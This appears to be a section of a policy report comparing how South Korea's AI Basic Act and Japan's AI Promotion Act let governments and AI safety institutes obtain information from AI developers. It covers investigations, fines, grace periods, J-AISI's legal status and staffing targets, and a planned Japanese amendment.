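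The ministry is likely to find more documents on high-impact AI. According to Shin & Kim, companies in this category must keep documents on their safety measures for five years. They must also publish the main points of their risk management plans, but can leave out trade secrets.

Industry disliked Article 40 from the start. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reports that it is widely considered one of the act's most controversial provisions. The ministry responded by including two exceptions in the draft decree. They give it discretion to skip an investigation if it already has enough evidence, or if someone has complained for an improper purpose, such as private gain or obstructing officials in their work.

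BSA did not think this was enough. It wanted the ministry to have reasonable grounds to believe a breach had occurred, and to get a court's permission before visiting a company. Otherwise, it argued, a mere complaint could expose the contents of a data centre or laboratory to inspection. According to Asia Business Daily, the ministry answered that general laws on administrative investigations and civil complaints already supply the standards and reduce the risk of abuse. BSA's worry about weak complaints is understandable, but outsiders rarely have good evidence about a model's safety work. Under a strict test, the ministry might be unable to see documents it may need to tell whether a suspicion is justified.

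Article 38 has a similar name but seems to do something different. Its heading in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's list refers to "fact-finding surveys, statistics, and indicators", which suggests that it covers data on the AI sector as a whole. An earlier ministry survey produced data of this kind, estimating that South Korea had about 2,500 AI companies and that the act could apply to about 1,800 of them, according to SBS's *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고* (2026).

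### Orders, fines and foreign companies

Before the ministry can fine a company for breaching the safety duties, it must order the company under Article 40 to stop or correct the breach. Only a company that ignores the order faces the fine, which Article 43 caps at 30 million won, as Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act* explains.

The government can fine a company for breaching the act's safety duties only if the company ignores an order. This limit probably doesn't apply to the whole act, although The Korea Herald writes that it does. Shin & Kim's more detailed note lists two breaches that can lead to a fine without a prior order: failing to tell users in advance that a product relies on high-impact or generative AI, and failing to appoint a domestic representative. Article 36 requires a representative from any AI company that has no address or office in South Korea and passes one of several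 size thresholds, such as a million daily users there. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) says that OpenAI and Google both meet these criteria.

Neither Shin & Kim nor Venture Square mentions a fine for refusing to hand over documents or let officials in. If Article 43 contains no such fine, the ministry would have to prove a breach by other means and order the company to correct it, and could fine the company only if it ignored the order. A company that had broken the law might therefore refuse to cooperate rather than reveal the breach.

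The fine is also very small for the companies Article 32 is aimed at. One of the size thresholds for appointing a representative is annual revenue of one trillion won, and 30 million won is 0.003 per cent of that. A large developer is more likely to comply to protect its reputation and its relations with the government than to avoid the fine. An order to stop could cost a company more than the fine if it had to suspend a service, but it is not clear that the ministry could use such an order to take a model off the market.

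### Could the ministry pass this work to Korea AISI?

Korea AISI may be able to require companies to hand over information or models through Article 39, whose heading in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's list is "Delegation of authority and entrustment of tasks". Delegation usually passes a power down to a subordinate office or a local government. Korea AISI is outside the ministry, so entrustment is the more likely route.

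The heading of Article 41 also suggests that the drafters expected outsiders to do some of the work. It refers to treating certain people as public officials "for purposes of applying penalty provisions". Korean laws often use such a rule so that offences like bribery apply to non-officials who carry out public tasks. The rule would make sense for staff who handled companies' confidential safety results, although the heading does not identify whom it covers.

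A heading alone does not show which tasks the ministry may entrust, or to whom. Korea AISI would be well suited to reviewing safety results, because the work is technical and the institute already studies how to assess models. Investigations would be harder to transfer to it. BSA describes the people who enter a company's offices under Article 40 as public officials, so institute staff might at most accompany them as experts.

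There is no sign that the ministry has entrusted either task to the institute. According to Shin & Kim's note on the decree, the safety results go to the minister, and the note does not mention a reviewer. According to BSA's comments, the proposed incident reports would go to the ministry. The government could have added such a role when it amended the decree in July 2026, but Shin & Kim's summary of that draft includes nothing on safety results or investigations. All these accounts could have omitted a short clause on entrustment, but companies would have good reason to want to know who was reading their submissions.

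The ministry could also ask Korea AISI for advice without entrusting anything to it, for example when an official receives a long technical document on a model's risks. The institute would see whatever the ministry decided to show it, subject to any rules on trade secrets. It would have no right to see the rest of the file or to make the company answer follow-up questions.

### How much of this operates now

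The ministry is running a grace period of at least one year from 22 January 2026, during which it does not normally carry out investigations or impose fines. ZDNet Korea reports an exception for cases such as fatal accidents and serious violations of human rights. The Korea Herald reports that the government may extend the period, depending on international standards and market conditions.

The grace period does not suspend the duties. In December 2025, when the government was planning to waive only the fines, BSA argued that companies would still have to comply from the first day and could still face demands for documents, site visits and orders. It wanted the government to postpone Articles 31 to 36 altogether. The ministry did not do so, but according to Shin & Kim, the final grace period covers investigations and corrective orders as well as fines.

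The safety duties may also have applied to no company when the act took effect. At a briefing on 20 January 2026, Kim Kyeong-man, the ministry official in charge of AI policy, said that no AI in South Korea or abroad met the criteria. ZDNet Korea reported that he described the duties as preparation for much more powerful future systems.

That statement may well be out of date. According to Asia Business Daily, the ministry had already said in September 2025 that no model reached 10²⁶ FLOPs but that it expected developers to release some that would. More than a year has passed since then. The ministry does not appear to have named any covered model, and outsiders cannot easily check because developers often keep their training computation secret. Even if a model passed the threshold, the ministry could still decide that it did not meet the condition on risk.

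The government does not seem eager to enforce the act more strictly. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, said in September 2026 that South Korea was in no position to slow down AI development, according to Seoul Shinmun. At the time, the ministry was revising its guidelines on high-impact AI, with an internal target of January 2027 and a deadline of the first half of 2027.

### An example: a model at twice the threshold

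Suppose a foreign developer with no office in South Korea trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs and offers it to two million daily users there. By the rule of thumb above, the model could have one trillion parameters and be trained on about 33 trillion tokens.

The model clearly passes the computation threshold. If it is among the most advanced models available, it probably meets the technology condition too. The developer might still argue that the model does not pose a broad and serious risk. If the ministry accepted that argument, Article 32 would not apply, and the developer would not have to submit any safety results.

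If all three conditions hold, the developer must assess and reduce the model's risks and set up a risk management system. Its domestic representative then submits the results to the science minister. Korea AISI receives nothing directly, but it may see the results if the ministry asks for its advice. The developer may also agree to let the institute test the model.

Suppose the model causes a serious accident and the developer learns of it at 9 a.m. on 1 March. If the ministry has adopted the draft notice unchanged, the developer must send it a first report by 9 a.m. on 2 March. If the developer sends that report on 2 March, it must then send the ministry a report on its first response by 9 March and a report on the outcome by 17 March.

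The developer might instead refuse to submit its safety results. After the grace period, the ministry could open an investigation, ask for documents and order the developer to comply, then fine it up to 30 million won if it ignored the order. During the grace period, the ministry would probably take none of these steps unless the model had caused a death or similarly serious harm.

Korea AISI might also ask to test the model itself, but under the present act the developer can decline. Refusing would not breach any of the duties that Article 40 covers, so the ministry could not order the developer to cooperate or fine it. ITIF's proposal to let the institute evaluate AI systems already in use would give it a clearer mandate to make such a request.

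## Does Japan's AI law mention its AI Safety Institute?

No, the AI Promotion Act does not mention J-AISI in any of its 28 articles or four supplementary provisions. The institute still depends on the government decision that created it in 2024. Some of its work fits under the Act, and the cabinet has included it in the AI plan that the Act requires. However, the cabinet can change that plan without the approval of the Diet, Japan's parliament.

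### How the government created J-AISI

According to the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a paper on strengthening J-AISI, the institute began with an instruction that Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, gave in December 2023 at a meeting of the AI Strategic Council, a panel of expert advisers. It opened in February 2024. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026) also links the founding to the Hiroshima AI Process, an effort to agree on international principles for advanced AI that Japan launched while chairing the G7 in 2023.

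Ten ministries and five government-affiliated organisations founded the institute, according to Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The group seems to have grown since. The institute's annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), lists the Cabinet Office and twelve other ministries and agencies, including the National Police Agency, the Digital Agency and the Ministry of Defense. The five organisations are IPA and four research bodies, which work on communications, informatics, industrial technology and general science.

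A steering committee and a liaison conference of the ministries discuss the institute's policy. The secretariat, which does the daily work, has six teams inside IPA. It had about 30 people in March 2026, including part-time staff, and some also hold posts at IPA or the research institute RIKEN. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also a senior executive at the insurance group Sompo Holdings.

### The "special situation"

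J-AISI's annual report describes the institute's situation as special in two passages. The English version, Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), uses the word "unique" instead. The first passage is mostly about how fast AI is developing and how many subjects AI safety now covers. J-AISI also points out that there was no earlier model for this kind of cooperation across ministries and countries. It sees working as part of government as one advantage of its position, because it can advance policy directly. The description of its situation as special or unique does not refer to the lack of a statute.

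The second passage describes the problems this causes. J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organisation", meaning its members belong to separate bodies and must follow different rules on handling information. The many bodies and several layers of governance make it hard for the institute to react quickly. Limits on public-sector pay also make it harder to hire AI experts, who are scarce everywhere.

The Diet could deal with several of these problems at once by passing an act that makes J-AISI a single organisation with its own staff, budget and information rules. An act that only named the institute, and left the same 13 ministries and agencies in charge of it, would not necessarily solve them.

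### What IPA's own statute covers

IPA is an incorporated administrative agency, a public body legally separate from the ministries that oversee it. A general act sets common rules for all such agencies, and each agency's own act defines what it may do. IPA's own act is the Act on Facilitation of Information Processing (Act No. 90 of 1970).

That act covers computing in general, including the security of information systems and the training of IT specialists. AI safety work most likely falls under these general tasks, because an AI model is a kind of information system and testing one resembles other work on software security and reliability. This is an inference from the act's subject, and a provision that mentioned AI safety evaluation would be a firmer basis.

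IPA's statute therefore probably allows it to host J-AISI but does not require it to. If the government moved or closed the secretariat, IPA could carry on with its other tasks.

The arrangement also affects what J-AISI can do in its own name. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum of cooperation with the American AI developer Anthropic, which covers sharing information about evaluations and developing tests. Such a memorandum generally records an intention to work together. J-AISI would presumably need IPA to be the legal party to an enforceable contract, such as one with a software supplier.

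Because no act lists J-AISI's functions, the government can change them by administrative decision. The original tasks were to study safety evaluation and its standards, study ways of carrying out evaluations, and work with foreign institutes. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office proposed four activities:

- creating guidelines, tests and other measures of AI safety
- building the ability to evaluate AI itself, including whether people could misuse frontier models
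- collecting, analysing and sharing information about AI, including reports of incidents
- leading international cooperation.

The second is a considerable expansion for an institute that had mainly published guides. The Cabinet Office did not suggest that this expansion needed new legislation. The only change it marked as requiring an amendment to the law was a plan to let the Cabinet Office share formal responsibility for J-AISI's work.

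### What the text of the Act contains

The word "institute" appears in Japanese Law Translation's English version of the Act, but as part of the term "research and development institute", not as a reference to J-AISI specifically. Article 6 defines the term as a university, a research corporation or another institute that researches and develops AI-related technology. These institutes are to make an effort to do research, share the results and train specialists. Some of J-AISI's partners, such as RIKEN, clearly belong to this category. J-AISI might too, since it develops evaluation tools, but Article 6 would give it no special status.

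The English version of the Act does not contain the word "safety". It uses "appropriateness" instead, and the risks listed in Article 3 include crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. "Appropriateness" is broad enough to include much of what J-AISI means by AI safety, which its annual report defines as including fairness, privacy, security and transparency.

The omission in the supplementary provisions is more telling. These provisions cover four subjects: when the Act takes effect, a later review, an amendment to another act, and technical adjustments to that amendment. The amendment adds AI policy to the tasks listed in the Act for Establishment of the Cabinet Office. The drafters therefore updated the statute of one organisation that would be working on AI, but did not add AI safety evaluation to IPA's statute, as they could have done in the same way.

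### Where J-AISI's work fits

Three provisions come close to describing what J-AISI does. They give tasks to the government, which can choose who carries them out.

Article 13 tells the government to issue guidelines and take "other necessary measures" to ensure that people develop and use AI appropriately. J-AISI and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) jointly run the committee that reviews Japan's AI guidelines for business. J-AISI has also written guides to evaluating AI systems and to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Testing a model could count as a "necessary measure". But J-AISI published both guides before the Diet passed the Act, so it evidently did not need Article 13 for this work.

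The AI Strategic Headquarters adopted its main guideline under Article 13 on 19 December 2025. The guideline encourages everyone involved in AI to take voluntary steps towards appropriate development and use. Japan's AI Safety Institute summarises the guideline in its factsheet but doesn't mention any role for itself. Even if the full text gave the institute a role, the headquarters could revise the guideline later.

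Article 17 covers international cooperation, including taking an active part in forming international norms. J-AISI represents Japan in the network of AI safety institutes, where it has led work on joint testing. The network met in Paris, Vancouver and San Diego in 2025, and in San Diego its members chose a new name that refers to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. J-AISI staff also hold posts on the Japanese side of a committee that writes international AI standards. This work fits Article 17 well, but a ministry could take it over without breaching the article.

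Article 18 requires an AI Basic Plan that contains a basic policy, the measures the government will take, and anything else needed to advance them. The plan can include J-AISI as one of those measures, but the article does not require this, so a future plan could leave the institute out.

J-AISI also has a more direct connection to Article 16, which covers government research into AI and its harms. The Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to provide technical support for this research, for example on deepfakes and discrimination in hiring.

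### The body that the Act does create

Articles 19 to 28, which create the AI Strategic Headquarters, show how the Diet gives a body a statutory basis. Article 19 establishes the headquarters under the cabinet, and Article 20 lists its tasks. Under Articles 21 to 24, the Prime Minister is the chair, the Chief Cabinet Secretary and the minister for AI strategy are deputies, and all the other ministers are members. The remaining articles cover administration and requests for cooperation, and let the cabinet settle further details by order.

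| | AI Strategic Headquarters | J-AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Article 19 of the AI Promotion Act | Government decision |
| Start | 1 September 2025 | February 2024 |
| Who belongs to it | Every minister | Ministries, agencies and five organisations |
| Main work | Drafts the AI Basic Plan and coordinates policy | Develops evaluation methods and advises the government |
| Where its tasks are set out | Article 20 | Government papers |
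| Secretariat | Cabinet Office | IPA |
| Could the government close it without the Diet? | No | Probably yes |

The Act does not make J-AISI part of the headquarters or require ministers to consult it. The headquarters is a committee of politicians and could not test a model itself, so it needs technical advice, and J-AISI is the obvious source. The Cabinet Office's own AI Policy Promotion Office has served as the headquarters' secretariat from the start.

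The cabinet might be able to attach J-AISI to the headquarters as an expert body by issuing an order under Article 28, without amending the Act. J-AISI would then have a legal basis in a cabinet order, which a later cabinet could repeal.

### Why the drafters left the institute out

The AI Strategic Council and a study group under it developed many of the ideas behind the Act. The Council's draft *Interim Report (Tentative)*, from around the end of 2024, recommended legislation for three purposes: a strong central body for AI policy, with a strategy or basic plan and clear authority to ask other agencies for help; government guidance on the appropriate use of AI; and government research into how companies develop and use it. These recommendations closely match the headquarters and plan in Chapters 3 and 4 of the Act, the guidelines in Article 13 and the research in Article 16.

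The council described J-AISI as a hub for knowledge about AI safety and considered its work important for keeping Japan's approach compatible with those of other countries. It expected J-AISI to continue its research and support the new central body, but did not recommend writing the institute into law.

The council's view of safety evaluation may explain this. It thought companies should generally assess the risks of their own AI systems, with help from outside experts and evaluation tools if necessary. Independent certification could come later, building on the work of J-AISI and international standards bodies. Under this approach, J-AISI would produce methods for others to use and would not need authority over anyone. The central body needed some authority because it would have to get ministries with their own interests to cooperate.

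The council also preferred to limit regulation to cases where voluntary efforts would not be enough. It worried that Japanese companies, which it considered careful about compliance, might hold back new products if they faced new rules. This is a reason not to give J-AISI powers over companies, but it does not explain why the Act could not name the institute and list its research tasks, since that would have placed no burden on business.

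The government had settled on the same structure by December 2024. The Cabinet Office's outline of the bill, which it prepared for the office that checks draft legislation, begins with a summary of what the bill would do. The summary lists basic principles, a basic plan and an "AI Strategic Headquarters" (then a provisional name), but no safety institute.

The council gave no explicit reason for leaving J-AISI out, and it is unclear whether any minister explained the omission to the Diet in 2025. The most likely reason is that the institute already existed and nobody thought its work at the time required an act. Public opinion does not seem to have been the obstacle. In a survey the council cited, 77 per cent of respondents in Japan thought AI needed regulation, and only 13 per cent thought they could use it safely under the existing rules.

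### The AI Basic Plan and the target of 200 staff

The government soon decided that J-AISI was too weak. In January 2026, METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) described its staff and budget as fragile and its safety and security functions as insufficient. The Cabinet Office was harsher that April. It found that J-AISI could not build evaluation tools or run evaluations by itself, and mainly produced guides for companies. J-AISI presents its open-source evaluation tool, released in September 2025, as one of its achievements, but the Cabinet Office points out that J-AISI had paid NEC and other companies to develop it.

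Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025) reported that the cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. According to J-AISI's annual report, the plan calls for fundamentally strengthening the institute and immediately increasing its staff to roughly double the current number. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) had reported the same goal from a draft earlier that month. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026) adds that the strengthened institute is to carry out technical evaluations.

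The widely reported figure of 200 people is official, but it is a separate and looser target. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi gave it in her instructions to the AI Strategic Headquarters on 19 December 2025, four days before the cabinet adopted the plan. She told ministers Kimi Onoda and Ryosei Akazawa to bring together people from industry, universities and every ministry, with the aim of building a 200-person institute comparable to Britain's. The Cabinet Office reproduced the instruction in its April paper, alongside a roadmap with smaller numbers.

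| Staff target | Where it comes from | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| About double the current staff | AI Basic Plan, December 2025 | Immediately |
| 60 | Cabinet Office roadmap, April 2026 | Fiscal year 2026, ending in March 2027 |
| 100 | Cabinet Office roadmap, April 2026 | Fiscal year 2028, ending in March 2029 |
| 200 | Prime Minister's instruction, December 2025 | None given |

If the government follows the roadmap, J-AISI will have only 100 of the 200 people in early 2029. Some of the early growth will also be temporary. The Cabinet Office was arranging for ministries to lend the institute 13 officials, most of them for one or two years. They would bring useful contacts, but many would leave soon after learning the job.

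J-AISI's funding has grown faster than its staff. In its supplementary budget for fiscal year 2025, the government set aside 8.8 billion yen to strengthen the institute, about 23 times the 380 million yen of the year before. It did so without changing the institute's legal status. The Cabinet Office blamed J-AISI's weakness on a shortage of people and money, and the government can evidently provide more of both without a new act.

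The government then began work on a second plan. A Cabinet Office discussion paper from April 2026 lists strengthening J-AISI as one of six themes for the revision. In the draft of the second AI Basic Plan, which went to the headquarters that summer, the government again promises to strengthen the institute fundamentally, with more technical experts and better evaluation facilities, but the passage on J-AISI gives no staffing figure. The government also promises a system for using evaluation results to improve rules, guidelines and the ministries' own practices. This system could give J-AISI more influence than extra staff would, because no statute currently requires anyone to act on its findings.

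### What a place in the plan secures

A cabinet decision commits the whole government, so a ministry that had agreed to the plan would find it awkward to refuse to help J-AISI. The draft second plan also lists the ministries responsible for each measure, with the Cabinet Office leading the work to strengthen the institute. This makes it easier to see who is at fault if a measure isn't carried out.

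The plan also links J-AISI to the Act indirectly. Article 20 makes promoting the plan's implementation one of the headquarters' tasks. As long as the plan calls for strengthening J-AISI, the headquarters, a statutory body, is responsible for promoting that measure.

This protection lasts only as long as the plan's current wording. Under Article 18, the government changes the plan by the same procedure it uses to adopt it, and it had a draft replacement ready little more than six months after the first plan. A future cabinet with other priorities could remove J-AISI from the plan just as quickly. A South Korean government would need parliament's agreement to remove Article 12 of the AI Basic Act.

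The plan also cannot guarantee J-AISI's funding, because the Diet has to approve the budget. The plan cannot place duties on companies either. Politicians in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) hope J-AISI will test developers' models before release. The plan gives J-AISI a reason to ask for this, but developers can refuse.

### Could J-AISI still get a place in law?

On 19 December 2025, the day of Takaichi's instruction, an LDP committee made the closest thing to a legislative proposal. It wanted the Cabinet Office to share formal responsibility for J-AISI's work with METI and the Digital Agency, which hold that responsibility through their oversight of IPA. It also called for stable operating grants from the Cabinet Office and METI, and for J-AISI to be able to pay experts more than civil servants earn.

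In its April paper, the Cabinet Office noted that shared responsibility would require amending a law. It wanted the government to consider the amendment and the funding by about the end of spring 2026. It did not say which law, but IPA's statute is most likely, since one would expect that statute to name the ministers who oversee the agency.

Such an amendment could be fairly modest, such as adding the Prime Minister, who heads the Cabinet Office, as one of the ministers overseeing certain IPA tasks. J-AISI would gain a statutory basis only if the amendment also named the institute or required IPA to maintain one. A clause that only gave IPA the task of evaluating AI safety would provide a statutory basis for that work but not for the institute.

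There is no clear sign that the government has taken the idea further. The draft second plan does not mention the amendment in its passage on J-AISI, and the institute's July 2026 overview still places the secretariat in IPA.

Article 2 of the AI Promotion Act's supplementary provisions requires the government to review how the Act is working, taking account of international trends in AI policy and changes in society and the economy, and to take any measures the review shows are necessary. The clause sets no deadline, whereas many Japanese acts require a review after a fixed period such as three or five years. It also does not list any subjects the review must cover, so the government could complete one without considering J-AISI.

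The draft second plan makes an early review more likely. In it, the government promises to keep its AI rules, including the Act, under constant review because more capable AI is creating more complex and serious risks. It separately promises to strengthen J-AISI, but does not suggest that the Act should mention the institute.

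## What information can be demanded under Japan's law, and by whom?

Under the AI Promotion Act, the Japanese government can ask a company for information about its AI but cannot punish the company for refusing. Article 16 makes the government responsible for gathering information, Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate with government measures, and Article 25 lets the AI Strategic Headquarters ask anyone for help. None of these articles mentions J-AISI, which depends on what companies and foreign institutes agree to share. The government plans to amend the Act, partly because some companies did not cooperate with its inquiries.

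### The government's task in Article 16

In Japanese Law Translation's English version, Article 16 has the heading "Research and Study". It gives the national government four tasks:

- collect information on trends in the development and use of AI, in Japan and abroad
- analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate development or use of AI infringes citizens' rights and interests, and consider how to respond
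- carry out other research that helps to promote AI
- use the results to give guidance, advice and information to research institutes, businesses and others, or take "other necessary measures".

All of these are tasks for the government. No clause in Japan's law requires a company to answer a question, hand over a document or give access to a model. South Korea's science ministry can demand documents under Article 40 of the AI Basic Act, but a Japanese official acting under Article 16 can only request them.

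The phrase "other necessary measures" probably does not allow a binding demand, because a general phrase after a list of guidance and advice is unlikely to give the government enough authority to place a new duty on companies. Under Japan's general law on administrative procedure, guidance is also voluntary, and officials are not allowed to treat a company worse for declining to follow it.

A Cabinet Office working group began reviewing the Act on 28 October 2026. *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), an article on the news site 日本時事新聞, summarises the minutes of the first meeting. They include a comment that Article 16 assumes an infringement has already happened. The government might therefore be unable to ask for a report when harm is only likely. This is a fair reading of the article's task of analysing cases, but its task of collecting information on trends does not depend on an infringement.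 Officials could probably use that second task to ask about the hacking abilities of an unreleased model, though the company could still decline.

Another comment in the minutes was that voluntary information gathering worked in some areas but not in others, and that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law. The minutes do not identify the speakers.

### How much does "must cooperate" oblige?

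Article 7 is the only provision that might require a business to answer the government's questions. It applies to anyone who intends to develop or provide products or services that use AI, or to use AI in their business. They are to "endeavor" to become more efficient and create new industries through AI, and they "must" cooperate with the measures of national and local governments.

A request for information is probably one of these measures. Article 7 refers to what the government does under Article 4, which makes the government responsible for AI policy in general, and Article 16 is in a chapter called "Basic Measures". If so, a company that ignored a request would breach Article 7.

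The article does not define cooperation. A company could send officials a link to its published safety report and claim to have cooperated, and no provision lets the officials rule the reply inadequate. Cooperation must also follow the Act's basic principles, which include transparency and the competitiveness of Japan's AI industry. A Japanese company could cite competitiveness as a reason to protect its trade secrets.

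Lawyers describe the duty differently. White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* gives the strictest reading, that businesses must "comply" with government policies, but adds that the Act describes no penalty. The Japanese law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025) calls the Act a non-binding framework law with only "effort-based" and "cooperation" obligations. FPF sees only a duty of effort, but it relied on a machine translation and may have applied the word "endeavor" to the wrong part of the article. The Cabinet Office's November 2025 summary uses "must".

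The official wording supports a real duty, but the duty makes little difference because the Act contains no fines and no power to order a company to answer or to inspect its offices. According to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026), AI providers can currently decide whether to respond to government inquiries.

Article 6 is weaker still, requiring universities and other institutes that research and develop AI only to "endeavor" to cooperate. A company with a public chatbot clearly falls under Article 7, but a laboratory with no plans for a product might argue that Article 6 applies.

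Foreign companies are probably covered too. White & Case notes that the Act sets no territorial limit and does not distinguish between Japanese and foreign businesses. The government's main guideline under Article 13 expressly includes overseas businesses. But the Act does not require a foreign company to appoint a representative in Japan, so officials may have no one in the country to send questions to.

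### Publicity as a sanction

FPF considers publicity the Act's real means of enforcement. It cites Japanese news reports that the government could probably name companies in serious cases, and argues that the damage to their reputation could be a powerful deterrent. Oh-Ebashi is more cautious, writing that people involved in policy discussions have suggested naming companies that do not cooperate, but that there is no formal mechanism for doing so.

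Oh-Ebashi's account fits the text better, since no article mentions publishing names. The closest provision is the part of Article 16 on giving information to businesses and "other people", which the government might cite to warn the public about a product. A minister can also criticise a company at a press conference without any special power. Such publicity would probably worry a Japanese company with cautious corporate customers more than a foreign developer whose users pay little attention to Japanese policy.

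### Requests by the AI Strategic Headquarters

Article 25 lets the AI Strategic Headquarters ask for help with its work. Under paragraph 1, it can request materials, opinions and explanations from ministries, local governments, incorporated administrative agencies and some other public corporations. Under paragraph 2, it can ask anyone else, including a private company, for cooperation, but only if it finds this "particularly necessary". Paragraph 2 does not list materials or explanations, though "necessary cooperation" is broad enough to include them.

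Neither paragraph expressly requires the recipient to agree. For public bodies this hardly matters, because every minister belongs to the headquarters and a ministry can't easily refuse its own minister. But a company could decline a request under paragraph 2, and it would face no penalty even if declining breached Article 7.

IPA, which hosts J-AISI's secretariat, is an incorporated administrative agency, so the headquarters can ask it for materials, presumably including those J-AISI holds. However, Article 25 does not give IPA or J-AISI the power to ask anyone else for materials.

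Article 25 could affect what companies are willing to share. If a developer gives J-AISI confidential test results, the headquarters could ask IPA for a copy, and the article has no exception for trade secrets. IPA might refuse because of a promise to the developer, but the developer could not be sure that it would.

J-AISI is also linked to the headquarters through its director, Akiko Murakami. The Cabinet Office's minutes of a September 2025 meeting list her as a member of the expert panel on AI strategy, whose members the Prime Minister appoints. She can tell the panel what J-AISI has found, but her seat gives her no power over companies. Executives from two Japanese AI companies, Sakana AI and ABEJA, are also members, so the panel would be an awkward place to discuss a competitor's confidential results.

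### Has the government used Article 16?

The best-known possible case concerns Grok, an AI service from Elon Musk's xAI available on the social media platform X. In January 2026, people were using Grok to make and post sexualised images of real people without their consent. The Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards and sent it written questions about how it prevented such images, according to The Straits Times' *Musk's Grok AI faces scrutiny from Japan over sexualised images*. Bernama (2026) reports that the government also asked X for its plan to deal with the problem.

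On 16 January, Kimi Onoda, then the minister for AI strategy, said X had not yet responded, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). She said the government would consider every option, including legal measures, if the situation did not improve. Bernama mentions guidance under the AI Promotion Act as a possible next step.

These events closely match Article 16, since the Cabinet Office was gathering information on an apparent infringement of people's rights and considering guidance. But none of the three reports mentions the article, and the Cabinet Office did not need the article's authority to send a letter. It is unclear whether X eventually answered or the government issued any guidance.

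The case is weak evidence that publicity works. Earlier that week, xAI had said it was stopping its Grok chatbot from creating sexualised images of real people, although Onoda said people could still make them. Japan's criticism may have contributed to xAI's decision, but the EU, Canada and California were also investigating, and Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had restricted access to Grok.

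There is no sign that J-AISI took part. The Straits Times reports that the Cabinet Office wanted to coordinate possible measures with the Justice Ministry, the National Police Agency and the Communications Ministry, but does not mention the institute. J-AISI could have advised the Cabinet Office privately, since the Office wants the institute's technical support on subjects that include deepfakes.

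South Korea responded more firmly. On 14 January its media regulator required X to set up measures to protect young people from harmful content on Grok, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Media and Communications Commission ordered X to establish safety measures* (2026). The regulator must have relied on a law other than South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect eight days later.

There is better evidence that the Japanese government has used Article 16 with other companies, or perhaps with X. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026), the Cabinet Office's working group wrote in a draft outline of 18 November 2026 that the government had carried out inquiries under the article and that some businesses had not cooperated. The working group did not identify the businesses or the inquiries. Naming the businesses could have put public pressure on them, so the government does not seem to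 use publicity routinely as a sanction.

Other Japanese laws give the government stronger powers to collect information. In July 2026, the communications ministry formally collected reports from five entities, including Google and X, under an act on online platforms. Its notice, *Recommendations, etc. Concerning Violations of the Publication Obligations Stipulated in Article 28* (2026), concerns information that the act requires them to publish. The Cabinet Office had no comparable power under the AI Promotion Act when it sent X its questions about Grok.

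### How J-AISI obtains information

J-AISI can get information most directly through an agreement with a developer. Its memorandum with Anthropic is one example, but it probably does not oblige the company to hand over a particular document or model. J-AISI can also test any publicly available model. If people can use a model only through the developer's service, testing it would not show what the developer found before release or what the model could do without its safeguards.

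J-AISI's guides to evaluation and red teaming help companies test their own systems. A company that follows the guides does not have to send J-AISI the results.

Some companies publish information through the Hiroshima AI Process. In December 2024, the G7 finalised a questionnaire on how developers of advanced AI apply its voluntary code of conduct. According to the factsheet of the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), 25 organisations had responded by March 2026, including nine Japanese companies. The OECD publishes the responses, so J-AISI gets only public information this way.

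Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* reports that the government adopted a newer code on training data in August 2026. Companies that accept the code notify the government and describe on their websites what kinds of data they used and how they collected them. The code is not binding and is mainly meant to protect intellectual property. The disclosures may help J-AISI understand how a developer built a model, but they are unlikely to reveal much about dangerous capabilities.

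Foreign institutes can also share what they learn with J-AISI. The international network's joint tests give J-AISI direct experience of their methods. J-AISI probably sees less of their private work with companies, because they may have promised developers to keep the results confidential.

### The example developer in Japan

The foreign developer in the Korean example has no office in South Korea, two million daily users there and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. The table compares its position under the two countries' present AI laws. The Korean column applies if the model meets all three conditions for the safety duties and the grace period has ended.

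| Step | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| The developer offers the model | It must assess and reduce risks, and submit the results to the science minister | It has no duty to submit anything |
| Officials need a local contact | It must have a domestic representative | It does not need one |
| The model causes a serious accident | It must send the ministry three reports, if the ministry has adopted the draft notice | It has no duty to report under the AI Promotion Act |
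| The government wants documents | The ministry can demand them if it suspects a breach | The government can ask, and the developer "must cooperate" |
| The developer refuses to comply | The ministry can order it to correct a breach, then fine it up to 30 million won if it ignores the order | The government can give guidance or criticise it in public |
| The safety institute asks to test the model | The developer can decline | The developer can decline |

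Japan's AI Promotion Act has no computation threshold and sets no deadline for developers to report accidents. The Cabinet Office might first hear of an accident from the press and then send the developer questions. Other laws could still apply, such as the personal information law if the accident exposed users' data.

The practical difference is smaller during South Korea's grace period, except after an incident as serious as a fatal accident. Japan's Act gives the government no stronger power in such a case.

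### The planned amendment

Japan's law may soon be closer to South Korea's. On 27 November 2026, a government panel presented the outline of a bill to amend the Act, as Jiji Press reports in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The government aims to submit the bill to the Diet's 2027 ordinary session. Akihisa Shiozaki, state minister at the Cabinet Office, said the rules would ensure that the state could collect enough information about AI when necessary or urgent, according to VOV's *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*.

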